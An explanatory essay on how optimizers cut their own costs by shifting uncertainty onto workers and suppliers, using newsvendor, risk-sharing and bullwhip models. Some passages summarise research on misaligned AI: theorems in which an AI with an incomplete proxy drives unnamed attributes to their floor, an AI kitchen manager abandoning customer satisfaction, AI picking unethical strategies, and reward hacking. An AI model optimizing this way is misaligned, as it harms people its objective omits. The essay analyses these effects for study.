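# Optimizers that cut their own expected cost by moving uncertainty onto people their objective leaves out

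## What it means to move uncertainty onto someone else

A shop schedules six people for a Saturday because Saturdays are usually busy. It rains, few customers come in, and at noon the manager sends two of the six home without pay for the rest of their shift. Sales are still poor, but the shop has stopped paying for labor it can't use. The two employees lose half a day's wages they were counting on, and they had no notice to make plans for the free afternoon. The weather is as unpredictable as before, but some of the variation it caused in the shop's profits now falls on the employees' pay.

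This happens often enough to show up in scheduling records. Farkas (2025), in *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, used data on nearly a million employees of small US restaurants and shops, and found that the gap between the hours people had on the schedule the day before and the hours they worked grew by about 4% in light rain and by more than a third on some of the wettest days. (Some of that could be staff who couldn't get to work, as Farkas allows.)

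Uncertainty adds costs for whoever bears it, so moving it onto someone whose costs are left out of the calculation appears to add none. Any person or software responsible for keeping one organization's average costs down will eventually encounter this option.

### The terms

An optimizer is any procedure that picks the action scoring best on a stated objective. It can be a reorder formula in a spreadsheet, a policy that a program has learned from experience, or a manager following a staffing rule. The objective is the quantity the optimizer minimizes or maximizes. For a shop, it might be wages paid for idle hours plus sales lost to long queues.

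It matters who moves the uncertainty, because the person who sends staff home is often not the person who chose the objective. Susan Lambert's 2008 article "Passing the Buck" is about labor practices that transfer risk onto hourly workers, and its Scholars Strategy Network summary mentions the daily accountability requirements that put pressure on front-line managers. In a case like this, a manager moves the uncertainty because an incentive from above makes it sensible, and no algorithm needs to be involved.

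Expected cost is the average cost over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a one-in-four chance of losing 200 has an expected cost of 50. Variance is the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. An employee who works 15 hours in half of all weeks and 35 in the other half works a mean of 25 hours. Every week differs from that mean by 10 hours, so the variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. Risk aversion is a willingness to pay to make an outcome less variable while its mean stays the same. This employee is risk-averse if they would give up some pay to work 25 hours every week. A risk-neutral party would pay nothing for that change, because it cares only about the mean.

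An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a decision and doesn't count in it. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) applies this idea from economics to optimization, where an externality is an effect that the objective function does not reflect. A footnote adds that people can be internal to an organization and still have no input into what it optimizes. Hourly employees are often in that position, and the objective includes them only as a wage cost. Other people affected have no relationship to the organization at all. *POTs* (2018), a paper on tools for resisting optimization systems, uses the ride-hailing company Uber as its main example and includes non-users, along with drivers and riders, among the people around Uber's system. All of these people can be omitted parties, meaning people whom the optimizer's choices affect but whose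 costs do not appear in its objective.

This can happen without anyone intending harm. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, point out that whoever builds an optimization model must choose the decision, the objective and the constraints, and that each choice leaves out most of the world. In their public transit example, a model might represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. Such a model would leave out the driver's weekly schedule.

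### Why a risk-neutral firm still gains from lower variance

If an optimizer minimizes only its average cost, how far outcomes spread around that average should not affect its choices. Why, then, would it act to remove variance?

An optimizer can cut its expected cost by moving uncertainty onto someone else because its costs are usually convex in the quantity that varies. When a cost is convex, its average as the quantity varies is at least as high as the cost of staying at the mean. Suppose a seller stocks 100 units, and each unit too many or too few costs 10. If demand is 100 every day, the seller loses nothing. If demand is 80 on half of the days and 120 on the others, average demand is still 100, but the seller loses 200 every day, because surpluses and shortages both add to the cost instead of canceling out.

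The textbook version of this is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose how many papers to buy before knowing how many customers will come. Each paper short has one cost, and each paper left over has another. Expected cost is lowest when the probability that demand is at or below the order equals the shortage cost divided by the sum of the two costs. If the two costs are equal, that probability is one half, and if the demand distribution is also symmetric, the seller should order the mean.

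For normally distributed demand there is an exact formula. Rossi, in *The Newsvendor problem*, derives the expected cost of any order Q:

(o + u) × σ × [zΦ(z) + φ(z)] − u(Q − μ)

Here o is the cost of a surplus unit and u the cost of a missing one, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of demand, and z is the distance of the order from the mean in standard deviations, (Q − μ)/σ. The symbols Φ and φ stand for the standard normal distribution function and density. At the best order, Φ(z) equals u/(o + u). Put that in, and the term with zΦ(z) turns into u(Q − μ), which cancels the term at the end. What remains is

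lowest expected cost = (o + u) × σ × φ(z).

With both unit costs at 10 and a standard deviation of 20, z is zero, the density there is about 0.4, and the cost is 20 × 20 × 0.4, or about 160. This cost doesn't depend on mean demand, so a seller who averages a thousand customers and one who averages a hundred both pay about 160 if their demand has the same standard deviation. Halving the standard deviation cuts the cost to about 80. A firm with no risk aversion would therefore pay up to about 80 per period for that steadier demand, just to lower its average cost.

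When the two costs differ, the best order differs from mean demand. Snyder's *Source code for stockpyl.newsvendor*, part of a software library for inventory planning, gives an example in which a missing unit costs 0.70, a surplus unit costs 0.18, and demand has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. The best order is 56.6 units. The additional 6.6 units are a buffer, which is anything that absorbs a mismatch between supply and demand. Stock is the obvious kind of buffer, but spare capacity and waiting time are buffers too.

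Variance is a slightly crude measure of the uncertainty moved, because expected cost can fall when variance rises. Khanra and Soman (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Newsboy Model*, recount that Gerchak and Mossman showed in 1992 that expected mismatch cost rises with the variability of demand, and that Ridder, van der Laan and Salomon produced a counter-example in 1998. Another is easy to build. Suppose both unit costs are 10 and demand misses its mean by 20 every day, up or down at random. The variance is 400 and the expected cost is 200. If demand instead equals its mean on 99% of days and misses by 300 on the rest, again at random, the variance rises to 900 but the expected cost drops to 30. This can't happen with normal demand, where the cost is proportional to the standard deviation. It can happen when demand has rare, huge spikes, and then someone has to look at the whole distribution.

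So far the firm has had to commit before it knows demand. Now suppose the units are hours of labor, and the firm can wait until it knows demand before calling in exactly the labor it needs. No worker is idle and no customer goes unserved, so the mismatch cost falls from 160 to zero. Restaurants can get fairly close to this. *Call to Duty*, a study of 25 restaurants in one US chain, covers schedules that servers received about two days ahead and others they received in real time.

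The fluctuation has moved to the staff, though. They used to work the mean number of hours every day, and now their hours have a standard deviation of 20. This is a variance transfer, a choice that lowers the variance of the optimizer's own outcome and raises the variance of someone else's. The zero also covers only the costs that the firm counts. Alon Bergman, who studied turnover among home health care nurses, told Knowledge at Wharton that large companies work out how a change in pay might affect turnover, but that "nobody quantifies" how volatile schedules affect people's decisions to quit.

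### A two-party example

The newsvendor calculation has only one party's costs in it. To see what the omission does, put in a second.

A firm and another party face a shock with a mean of zero and a variance of 100. It could be a coin flip between gaining 10 and losing 10. The other party bears a share a of the shock and the firm bears the rest. Someone who bears a tenth of a shock has swings a tenth as large, and since variance squares distances, a hundredth of the variance. Suppose that a swing of size x costs the firm 0.5x² and costs the other party 4.5x². Because the shock averages zero, the expected value of its square is just its variance, and the expected costs (call them risk costs) are:

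- for the firm, 0.5(1 − a)² × 100
- for the other party, 4.5a² × 100

The numbers 0.5 and 4.5 are invented. They represent a case where a given swing is nine times as bad for the other party as it is for the firm. The other party might be an employee with rent due and no savings, and the firm a company with a line of credit.

| Share a borne by the other party | Firm's risk cost | Other party's risk cost | Joint cost |
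|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 125 |
| 1 | 0 | 450 | 450 |

Joint cost is lowest at a = 0.1, where it totals 45. An optimizer that counts only the firm's cost sets a = 1, because that reduces the firm's cost to zero. Compared with a = 0.1, this saves the firm 40.5 and costs the other party an additional 445.5. There are formal results on how far an optimizer will push things that its objective leaves out, but in this example the push to the extreme can be seen in the firm's column, where the cost keeps falling until a reaches 1.

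The best share isn't zero, even though the other party is hurt much more by uncertainty, because the first small part of a shock does them almost no harm. Moving 1% of it saves the firm about 1 and adds less than 0.05 to the other party's cost. So "never pass on any uncertainty" would be the wrong rule even in this case. If the two coefficients are swapped, so that the firm is the fragile one, the best share becomes 0.9. Insurers make a living by taking on uncertainty in cases like this. The firm-only optimizer still sets a = 1, and the joint cost is 50, only modestly above the best possible 45. It makes the same choice in both cases because its objective doesn't include which party is more fragile.

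The average outcome is the same in every row of the table because the shock has a mean of zero, and so does any share of it. An auditor has to measure spread to catch a variance transfer, since comparing the other party's average pay at a = 0.1 and at a = 1 will show no difference, even though the standard deviation of that pay rises from 1 to 10.

Farkas builds a related model of shift work. Demand again has a shock that averages zero, and the worker's dislike of a changed shift grows with the square of the gap between scheduled and worked hours. The difference is that this employer can't ignore the dislike, since the worker will refuse the job unless the wage makes up for it. The gap between scheduled and worked hours comes out as

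pε / 2(γ + pb)

where ε is the shock, p is the price of what the business sells, b reflects how quickly additional hours lose their value, and γ is the strength of the worker's dislike. A bigger γ means steadier hours. If γ equals pb, schedules move half as far as they would if the worker didn't mind. Here variance can still move, but it isn't an externality, because the employer pays for it. Whether real wages do this job is another matter, and Farkas finds that the lowest-paid workers have the most volatile hours, which is not what full compensation would look like.

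### Neighboring problems

A variance transfer is different from a rise in someone's average cost. If the shop permanently cuts everybody from 25 hours a week to 20, the staff are worse off, but their hours are certain. Nokhiz and colleagues describe a similarly steady externality, in which a company assigns time slots at the water cooler to shorten the wait and people lose the conversations they used to have there.

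In practice the two often occur together. If the units in Snyder's numbers are hours of labor, a firm that has to staff in advance pays for 56.6 hours, including a buffer, while a firm that can wait and see pays for 50 on average. The second firm's workers bear the fluctuation and also lose about 12% of their hours, because the buffer was paid work. In the rain data, too, hours on wet days are both lower on average and harder to predict.

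Moving variance onto someone else can also increase it. If the manager reacts to one wet morning by cancelling shifts for the whole week, the staff's hours vary more than the weather alone would have made them. The manager has passed on some of that variance and created the rest.

Reward hacking is a different problem. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, and it describes an optimizer that exploits a flaw in how its score is measured. Suppose the shop judges its manager on recorded labor hours, and the manager has staff clock out before they clean up. The recorded hours fall even though the staff do the same work. Some people use the term for any bad result of a badly chosen objective, but the narrow meaning is more useful here. Laufer and colleagues also list misspecified values and mismeasurement as separate ways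 for an optimization to go wrong. Accurate time records would stop the manager from hiding the cleaning hours, but they wouldn't help the employees sent home in the rain, because the saving on their wages was real and the shop had measured it correctly.

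## Why the party left out ends up with the variance

A firm that counts only its own cost moves all of a shock onto the other party, even when it would be best to move only a tenth of it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a more general result about what an optimizer does to anything its objective leaves out. The paper is about AI systems with incomplete goals, but the proof doesn't require the optimizer to be an AI.

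### Attributes that the objective doesn't name

In this model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, and more of any attribute is better. The optimizer pursues a proxy objective that depends on only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

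Theorem 1 also assumes that the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, and that the optimizer keeps raising the proxy toward its highest possible value. If the state of the world then settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the optimizer's best state leaves an unnamed attribute above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly doesn't change the proxy, which doesn't include it, but it reduces C and so leaves some slack. The optimizer can use that slack to raise an attribute that the proxy does name. The new state is possible and scores higher, so the original state wasn't the best one.

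Whether this does any harm overall can depend on the starting state. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper by Neth about the same model, gives an example with two equally valuable goods, x and y. A state is possible if neither good is negative and 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best state has both goods at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, even though no y is left.

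Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the end point in Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal", and they prove a second theorem about when it is bad. Roughly, if any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, then optimizing an incomplete proxy will push true utility below any given level, provided that some attribute the proxy omits has a low enough floor. Neth objects that this condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and that real floors may not be low enough for the theorem to apply. He suggests a simpler condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If this condition holds, an optimizer that runs to the end leaves the world worse than it was at the start.

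Neither paper applies the theorem to variance, so the next step goes slightly beyond their results. Neth notes that the attributes can be the well-being of different people, and shows in an appendix that they can also be expected or risk-weighted values, so the model can handle uncertainty.

One attribute can be party k's predictability, measured as minus the standard deviation of their hours, income or waiting time. In the two-party example, the shock had a standard deviation of 10. The resource limit is that the firm's and the other party's standard deviations must add up to at least 10, however they split the shock. If the other party can bear at most the whole shock, their predictability has a floor of −10. Optimizing only the firm's predictability then pushes the other party to that floor, which is the full transfer from before.

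This depends on C rising with party k's predictability, which means that steadier outcomes for them must always use up something the firm could have had. That assumption is reasonable for a shop deciding whether to send staff home, but not for a better sales forecast, which can make both the shop's costs and the staff's hours steadier. An optimizer that counts only the shop's costs would still choose the better forecast, and the staff would benefit incidentally.

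The theorem also describes only where the optimizer ends up and doesn't estimate how fast it gets there. A lot depends on the floor, which for an employee might be the point at which they quit, or a legal minimum. Someone who can easily find another job has a higher floor than someone who can't, so the same scheduling rule will affect them differently.

Actual Balance helps distinguish harmful transfers from harmless ones. If the firm in the two-party example initially bears the whole shock, transferring all of it to the other party raises the joint risk cost when that party is the fragile one and lowers it when the firm is the fragile one.

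Putting party k into the objective may not protect it if the objective gives it the wrong weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that include every attribute but weigh them against each other wrongly. When the set of possible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind will drive true value down to a level η or below if, and only if, true value is that low somewhere on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where raising one attribute means lowering another. In the paper's example, an AI runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. For some ways of weighing the two, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction completely.

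The same thing can happen with risk. Suppose an objective adds the firm's standard deviation to half of the other party's. Moving one unit of the shock to the other party takes 1 off the objective and adds 0.5, so the optimizer moves all of it, just as it did when the objective left that party out. Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that such proxies exist. How often a designer or a training process would produce one is an open question.

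### Buffers that look free

Hopp and Spearman (2004) argue in *To Pull or Not to Pull* that the variability in a production system is always absorbed by some mix of three buffers: stock, spare capacity and time. Managers choose the mix, but if a factory cuts its stock and changes nothing else, orders start to run late and the customers' time becomes the buffer. If customers then cancel, machines stand idle and the factory has unplanned spare capacity.

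Toyota deliberately chose spare capacity as its buffer. When car plants generally ran three shifts a day, it ran two ten-hour shifts with two-hour maintenance periods between them, and a shift that fell short could use the gap to catch up. This let Toyota get by on much less stock.

Hopp and Spearman define lean production as production with minimal buffering costs. If the calculation covers only one firm's costs, buffers that belong to someone else have a price of zero, so a cost minimizer will use as much of them as it can get. One such buffer is customers' waiting time. Another is the spare capacity an employee provides by keeping an afternoon free in case the shop calls, which never appears on the payroll if the shop pays only for hours worked. A retailer can also rely on stock that its supplier pays for.

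Firms sometimes make a related mistake with their own buffers. *Inventory-Time Buffers vs. Capacity Buffers Tradeoff in Project Production Systems* (2026), a simulation study of building projects, speculates that the construction industry favors stock and waiting time because they seem free, while spare capacity requires money up front. It attributes this to poor accounting, since stock ties up cash and delays can lead to damages. Better accounting would correct that mistake, but when a patient or customer does the waiting, even perfectly accurate accounts won't include the cost to them.

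People can move variance, create it or remove it, so one party can get rid of variance without another receiving it.

Dividing a shock between two parties reduces their total variance. If each bears half of a shock with a variance of 100, each has a variance of 25, for a total of 50. Pooling can also reduce costs. For example, ten shops with independent demand might each have a standard deviation of 20 and a mismatch cost of about 160 per period, or 1,600 in all. If they share one stockroom, the standard deviation of their combined demand is about 63, and the total cost falls to about 500. No supplier or employee has to absorb the difference, because high demand at one shop partly offsets low demand at another.

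Better engineering can remove variability at its source. Hopp and Spearman describe their work with Moog, a maker of precision valves, which streamlined its assembly and capped work in progress there. Assembly lead time fell from 23 days to 6, and service rose from below 50% to above 95%. They also mention variability that firms cause themselves, such as by rushing to meet sales targets at the end of a quarter.

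Lower variance doesn't always mean better performance. *An Examination of Some Factory Physics Principles* (Chen and Ye, 2015) gives counterexamples to the law of variability, a companion to the buffering law that says more variability always makes a production system perform worse. In one, jobs arrive at a machine exactly every two minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that processing takes between 0.1 and 1.9 minutes, with all times equally likely. No job ever waits, because each finishes before the next arrives. Now suppose that nearly every job takes 0.99 minutes, but about one in 200 takes 3 minutes. The mean is still one minute and the variance falls from 0.27 to 0.02, but the job behind a three-minute job has to wait.

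In Chen and Ye's other example, jobs pass back and forth through a network of four stations, each with a fixed rule about which jobs go first. In simulations, the number of jobs in the network stays under control when arrival and processing times vary widely, but keeps growing when they hardly vary. Chen and Ye add that a different priority rule could change this.

These counterexamples contradict the law of variability but not the buffering law. Because of them, an auditor who sees variance drop can't assume that anyone is waiting less.

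### Searching through many strategies

So far the optimizer has had one thing to adjust, such as the share of a shock that someone else bears. Scheduling or pricing software may compare thousands of strategies, which makes it more likely to choose one with costs that nobody counted. In *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) calculated how much more likely this becomes.

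"An unethical optimization principle" considers an AI that picks the strategy with the highest apparent risk-adjusted return for its owners. A fraction η of the strategies is unethical, which in the paper means that people might later punish the owners for using them, for example with fines or boycotts. The AI's estimates leave out the expected cost of that punishment. If the two kinds of strategy are equally good once every cost is included, the unethical ones have a higher mean apparent return, by an amount Δ. If the missing cost differs from strategy to strategy, their apparent returns are also more spread out, with a standard deviation larger by a factor of 1 + γ.

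Let p be the probability that the AI's choice is unethical. The Unethical Odds Ratio compares the odds of that with the odds of picking an unethical strategy at random:

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

How Υ changes as the number of strategies grows depends on the tails of the return distribution. If returns are normal and either Δ or γ is positive, p tends to 1, however small η is. The highest values in a large normal sample lie close together, so even a slight advantage eventually makes the best unethical strategy the best overall.

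Fat tails are the exception. If the chance of a return above x shrinks only like x^(−ν), as in a Pareto distribution, then the ratio approaches a finite limit:

Υ → (1 + γ)^ν

Here the best return is often far above all the others, and a fixed advantage of Δ stops mattering in the limit. The ratio can still be large. With ν = 7, it is about 1.4 when γ is 0.05 and about 17 when γ is 0.5.

Beale and colleagues also simulated a choice among 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical. This is how often an unethical one came out on top:

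| Advantage of the unethical strategies | Normal returns | Fatter tails (Student t, 12 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Mean higher by 0.5 | 41.4% | 20.4% |
| Standard deviation 20% larger | 54.0% | 33.7% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% |

In a variance transfer, the missing cost is the one that falls on the party left out. This doesn't quite fit the definition of "unethical" above, because a schedule that staff hate but never punish their employer for would count as ethical. The arithmetic still applies, as long as the strategies that shift uncertainty onto other people are about as good as the rest once everyone's costs are counted. A program that compares 10,000 rosters is then more likely than a manager who compares ten to choose one that depends on staff absorbing the fluctuations. Adjusting the return for risk doesn't prevent this, because the adjustment covers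 only the owners' risk.

The effect may be weaker in practice. Similar rosters have similar costs, so 10,000 of them may amount to far fewer independent options. The harmful strategies also have to score better than the alternatives, and sometimes they don't. *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a tournament in which language-model agents accumulated karma points, and the harmful strategy earned less on average and varied more from round to round. But removals reduced the agents' karma, so the score already included at least part of the harm. That fits the principle, which applies only when the objective doesn't account for the harm.

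### When the other party should bear the risk

Moving risk is often the right thing to do. The economic theory of when it makes everyone better off goes back to *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (Borch, 1962), which is about how insurers trade risks with one another. In 1968 Robert Wilson extended the theory to syndicates, groups that take on a gamble together and divide the result.

A division of risk is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. For risk-averse parties, this generally means that the value of an extra dollar to one party, relative to its value to another, is the same in every outcome. If an extra dollar were worth twice as much to Ann as to Bob when it rains, but half as much when it's dry, both would gain if Bob paid Ann on rainy days and she paid him on dry ones.

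The rule is simplest when each party has what economists call exponential utility, so that their attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are. With normally distributed payoffs, such a party values a gamble at

mean − variance / (2τ)

as in the teaching case *Ralph's heterogeneous partnership* (2017). Here τ is the party's risk tolerance, an amount of money that is larger for those who mind risk less. Each party's efficient share of the risk is its own tolerance divided by everybody's combined. The firm in the two-party example had nine times the other party's tolerance, which is why the best share for the other party was a tenth.

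Fixed shares are a special case. *Efficient risk sharing* (2000) notes that efficient rules are typically nonlinear, though they become linear if all the utilities are exponential, all logarithmic or all the same power. Linear rules also had a large role in Wilson's work. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected his main result by showing that when members hold different beliefs, linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary for a syndicate to exist. For an hourly employee, a sensible nonlinear rule might guarantee a minimum number of hours and allow some variation above it.

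A large firm can usually bear risk at a lower cost than a single person can. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, reports that Howard, in interviews with top executives, typically found a risk tolerance of about one-sixth of the book value of the firm's equity. A firm with $600 million of equity would then have a tolerance of $100 million. Suppose an employee has a tolerance of $10,000, an invented figure, and yearly earnings with a standard deviation of $3,000. By the formula above, this variation costs the employee $450 a year, but it would cost the firm less than five cents. The employee should be happy to give up a few hundred dollars of average yearly pay for steady earnings, and the firm should be happy to accept.

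The firm's advantage shrinks when the same shock hits everyone. If bad weather moves the earnings of 1,000 such employees up and down together, absorbing all of it costs the firm $45,000, or $45 per employee. With 10,000 employees, it costs $450 each, as much as if they bore the shock themselves, and the efficient rule is to split it evenly between the firm and the employees. This firm would therefore be much better at insuring employees against one person's bad month than against a recession.

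Those figures cover only the firm's dislike of risk, but a firm that schedules flexibly also saves on idle labor. Suppose matching hours to demand saves the firm $2,000 a year per employee and imposes the $450 risk cost on the employee. Moving the variation onto the employee is then efficient, and any raise between $450 and $2,000 leaves both better off. I think this is the best argument against banning variance transfers outright.

 

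Without a compensating raise, though, the firm keeps the whole $2,000 and the employee is $450 worse off. The firm would also switch to flexible scheduling even if it saved only $200, which it wouldn't do if it had to pay the employee $450.

Efficiency alone doesn't settle how much anyone should pay. *Optimal Risk Exchanges* points out that Borch's approach allows many agreements, some with large side payments, and it narrows them to one by also requiring long-run fairness to each participant. Borch found that the market won't in general reach an efficient outcome if everyone takes the price of risk as given, and that the participants have to negotiate. An omitted party usually has no part in that negotiation.

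A party that tolerates risk badly should sometimes bear it anyway, because it can influence the outcome. A supplier whose customer pays for every defect has little reason to prevent defects, so the supplier should bear some of that cost even if the customer is richer. This argument doesn't apply to employees whom a shop sends home on a wet Saturday, because they can't influence the weather.

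## A retailer's reorder rule and its supplier

A retailer's orders are its supplier's demand, so the retailer's reorder rule determines how steady the supplier's work is. Disney and Lambrecht (2008), in *On replenishment rules, forecasting and the bullwhip effect in supply chains*, study a reorder formula with one adjustable number. The formula is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much variance the retailer keeps and how much it passes on to the supplier.

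### The smoothing rule

At the end of each week, a shop looks at what customers wanted and orders more stock. Under the smoothing rule,

this order = last order + b × (demand − last order)

where b is a setting between 0 and 2 that the retailer chooses. If the last order was for 500 units and customers then wanted 600, the shop orders 600 when b is 1 and 550 when b is 0.5. At 1.5 it overshoots and orders 650. The average order equals average demand in every case, so the supplier's average sales are the same whatever the retailer chooses.

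Assume that demand has the same mean and variance every week and that each week is independent of the others. Let L be the delivery time in weeks, and let "stock" mean the units on hand minus any the shop owes to waiting customers. Then:

order variance / demand variance = b/(2 − b)

stock variance / demand variance = 1 + L + (1 − b)²/(b(2 − b))

The first formula comes from writing the rule out in full. Each order is a weighted average of all past demand, with weights b, b(1 − b), b(1 − b)² and so on, going back in time. Because the weeks are independent, the variance of the order is the demand variance times the sum of the squared weights, and that sum is b/(2 − b).

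Stock varies for two reasons. First, customers keep buying during the L + 1 weeks before a new order can reach the shelf, which contributes 1 + L however the shop orders. Second, a shop that smooths its orders leaves some sales unreplaced for a while. In any week, demand minus the order equals (1 − b)/b times the change in the order, so unreplaced sales, summed over the weeks, equal (1 − b)/b times the distance of the latest order from its mean. The last term is the square of (1 − b)/b multiplied by b/(2 − b).

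That term is zero when b is 1, so a retailer that counts only its own stock variance will choose b = 1. It then follows the ordinary practice of reordering what it sold, so its orders match its sales and the supplier faces the full fluctuation in customer demand.

Smoothing its orders slightly would cost the retailer almost nothing. Lowering b from 1 to 0.9 cuts the variance of orders by 18% and adds only about 0.01 to the stock ratio. Similarly, in the two-party example, the first small share of a shock barely harmed the other party.

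Disney and Lambrecht calculate how much stock a retailer would need at different settings. In their example, weekly demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, delivery takes two weeks, and the retailer wants to meet 99.5% of demand from stock.

| b | Order variance / demand variance | Safety stock needed, in weeks of demand | Demand met from stock if the retailer adds none |
|---|---|---|---|
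| 1 | 1.000 | 0.622 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.662 | 99.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.773 | 98.8% |
| 0.167 | 0.091 | 0.875 | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 1.446 | 92.8% |

Setting b to 0.5 removes two thirds of the order variance for 20 more units of stock. Setting it to 0.167 removes about 90% of the variance for an extra quarter of a week's stock. That extra stock is probably cheap for the two firms together, but it raises the retailer's safety stock by about 41%. If the retailer doesn't add it, unmet demand rises from 0.5% to 1.9%.

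A retailer that looks only at stock can't tell a setting that is easy on its supplier from one that is harmful. The stock formula gives 0.717 weeks of safety stock for both b = 0.333 and b = 1.667. The supplier would notice the difference, because order variance is 25 times higher at b = 1.667.

### When each firm minimizes its own cost

Now give the supplier costs of its own. It holds stock, and it also pays to change its production rate, through overtime in busy weeks and idle capacity in slow ones. Disney and Lambrecht let the supplier use the same kind of rule to schedule production, with its own setting. Both delivery times are one week, every cost is proportional to a variance, and all variances are equally expensive. The retailer pays only for stock variance. With demand variance as the unit of cost, the results are:

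| | Retailer's b | Retailer's cost | Supplier's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms copy the demand they see | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Each firm minimizes its own cost | 1 | 2 | 2.618 | 4.618 |
| The retailer minimizes the total and the supplier copies its orders | 0.35 | 2.740 | 0.990 | 3.730 |
| Both firms minimize the total | 0.38 | 2.620 | 0.939 | 3.559 |

Coordination lowers the total cost by 23%. Compared with the joint solution, the selfish retailer lowers its own stock variance by 0.62 but raises the variance of its orders by 0.76. The more variable orders disturb the supplier's stock and production, raising its cost by 1.68. (Disney and Lambrecht write that b is larger in the joint solution, but this must be a slip, since their tables show it falling from 1 to 0.38.)

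The supplier can't do much about this alone. Adjusting only the supplier's rule cuts the total cost from 5 to 4.618, while adjusting only the retailer's cuts it to 3.730, which is within 5% of the minimum. It therefore costs less overall for the retailer to absorb the fluctuations, but doing so would raise the retailer's own costs.

These figures rest on the simplifying assumption that costs rise with variance. Disney and Lambrecht repeat the calculation with costs that rise with the standard deviation, as in the newsvendor problem. A retailer minimizing only its own cost still chooses b = 1, and coordination still cuts the total cost by about a fifth, from 3.51 to about 2.8. The value of b that minimizes the total is lower still, at about 0.2.

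### Getting the retailer to smooth its orders

Moving to the joint solution costs the retailer 0.62, so it has no reason to do this unpaid. The supplier saves 1.68, so any payment to the retailer between those two amounts leaves both firms better off. Disney and Lambrecht suggest that the supplier make this payment by charging a lower price.

The lower price has to depend on steady orders, because if the retailer gets the discount anyway, b = 1 is still its cheapest setting. A contract can also limit changes directly. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes a common form in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then order the resulting amount.

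The retailer might also gain from faster delivery. Disney, Farasyn and colleagues (2006), in *Taming the bullwhip effect whilst watching customer service*, expect that a supplier receiving steadier orders could deliver faster, although they don't model this. By the stock formula, cutting delivery time by one week lowers the retailer's stock variance by 1, which is more than the 0.62 that smoothing adds. If steadier orders saved a full week, the retailer would be better off without any payment.

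Another solution is vendor-managed inventory, in which the retailer shares its sales and stock figures and the supplier decides what to send and when. The supplier can then plan production and deliveries together instead of reacting to orders.

Letting the supplier set the reorder rule can reverse the problem. A supplier that counted only the variance of its own shipments would set b close to zero and send nearly the same quantity every week, leaving the retailer with too much stock at some times and too little at others. Disney and Lambrecht report that contracts for this arrangement often include protections such as a right to return excess stock. Suppliers also object to the arrangement, because it can shift warehousing and stock costs onto them when their margins are already thin.

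Disney and Lambrecht also describe a bakery company that introduced supplier-managed stock in 2002. They measure how much its shipments of one product to a retailer's distribution center varied, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient fell from 1.14 before the change to 0.45 after it. Shipments from the center to the shops had a coefficient of 0.40 after the change, so the bakery was sending goods almost as steadily as the shops received them.

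Stock fell at both the bakery and the retailer, and products were available more often. This suggests that most of the variance disappeared instead of moving back to the retailer. The comparison has no control group, so other changes at the bakery could explain some of the improvement. However, Disney and Lambrecht saw similar figures for other products.

For some patterns of demand, the retailer should smooth its orders even if it considers only its own costs. Suppose busy weeks tend to be followed by quiet ones, with a correlation of −0.5 between one week's demand and the next's, and delivery takes one week. A retailer that fully replaces a busy week's sales gets the goods just as demand drops. Setting b to 0.8 instead of 1 lowers its stock variance by about 6% and its order variance by about 45%, so both the retailer and its supplier benefit.

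When busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, the retailer instead benefits from raising b. With a correlation of +0.5, raising b to 1.2 lowers its stock variance by about 8% and raises its order variance by about 23%.

Disney and Lambrecht also study a version of the rule that forecasts demand from recent sales. For most of the patterns of correlated demand they map, smoothing under this version reduces both stock variance and order variance, compared with a standard rule that makes the full adjustment every time. But real products may be concentrated in the less favorable patterns. Disney and Lambrecht advise firms to look at their own demand data before expecting both reductions.

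### The bullwhip effect

A retailer with b above 1 adds variance, so its orders to the supplier vary more than its sales do. This is called the bullwhip effect when the difference grows at each step up the supply chain. Procter & Gamble noticed it in diapers, where distributors' orders varied more than consumer demand could explain.

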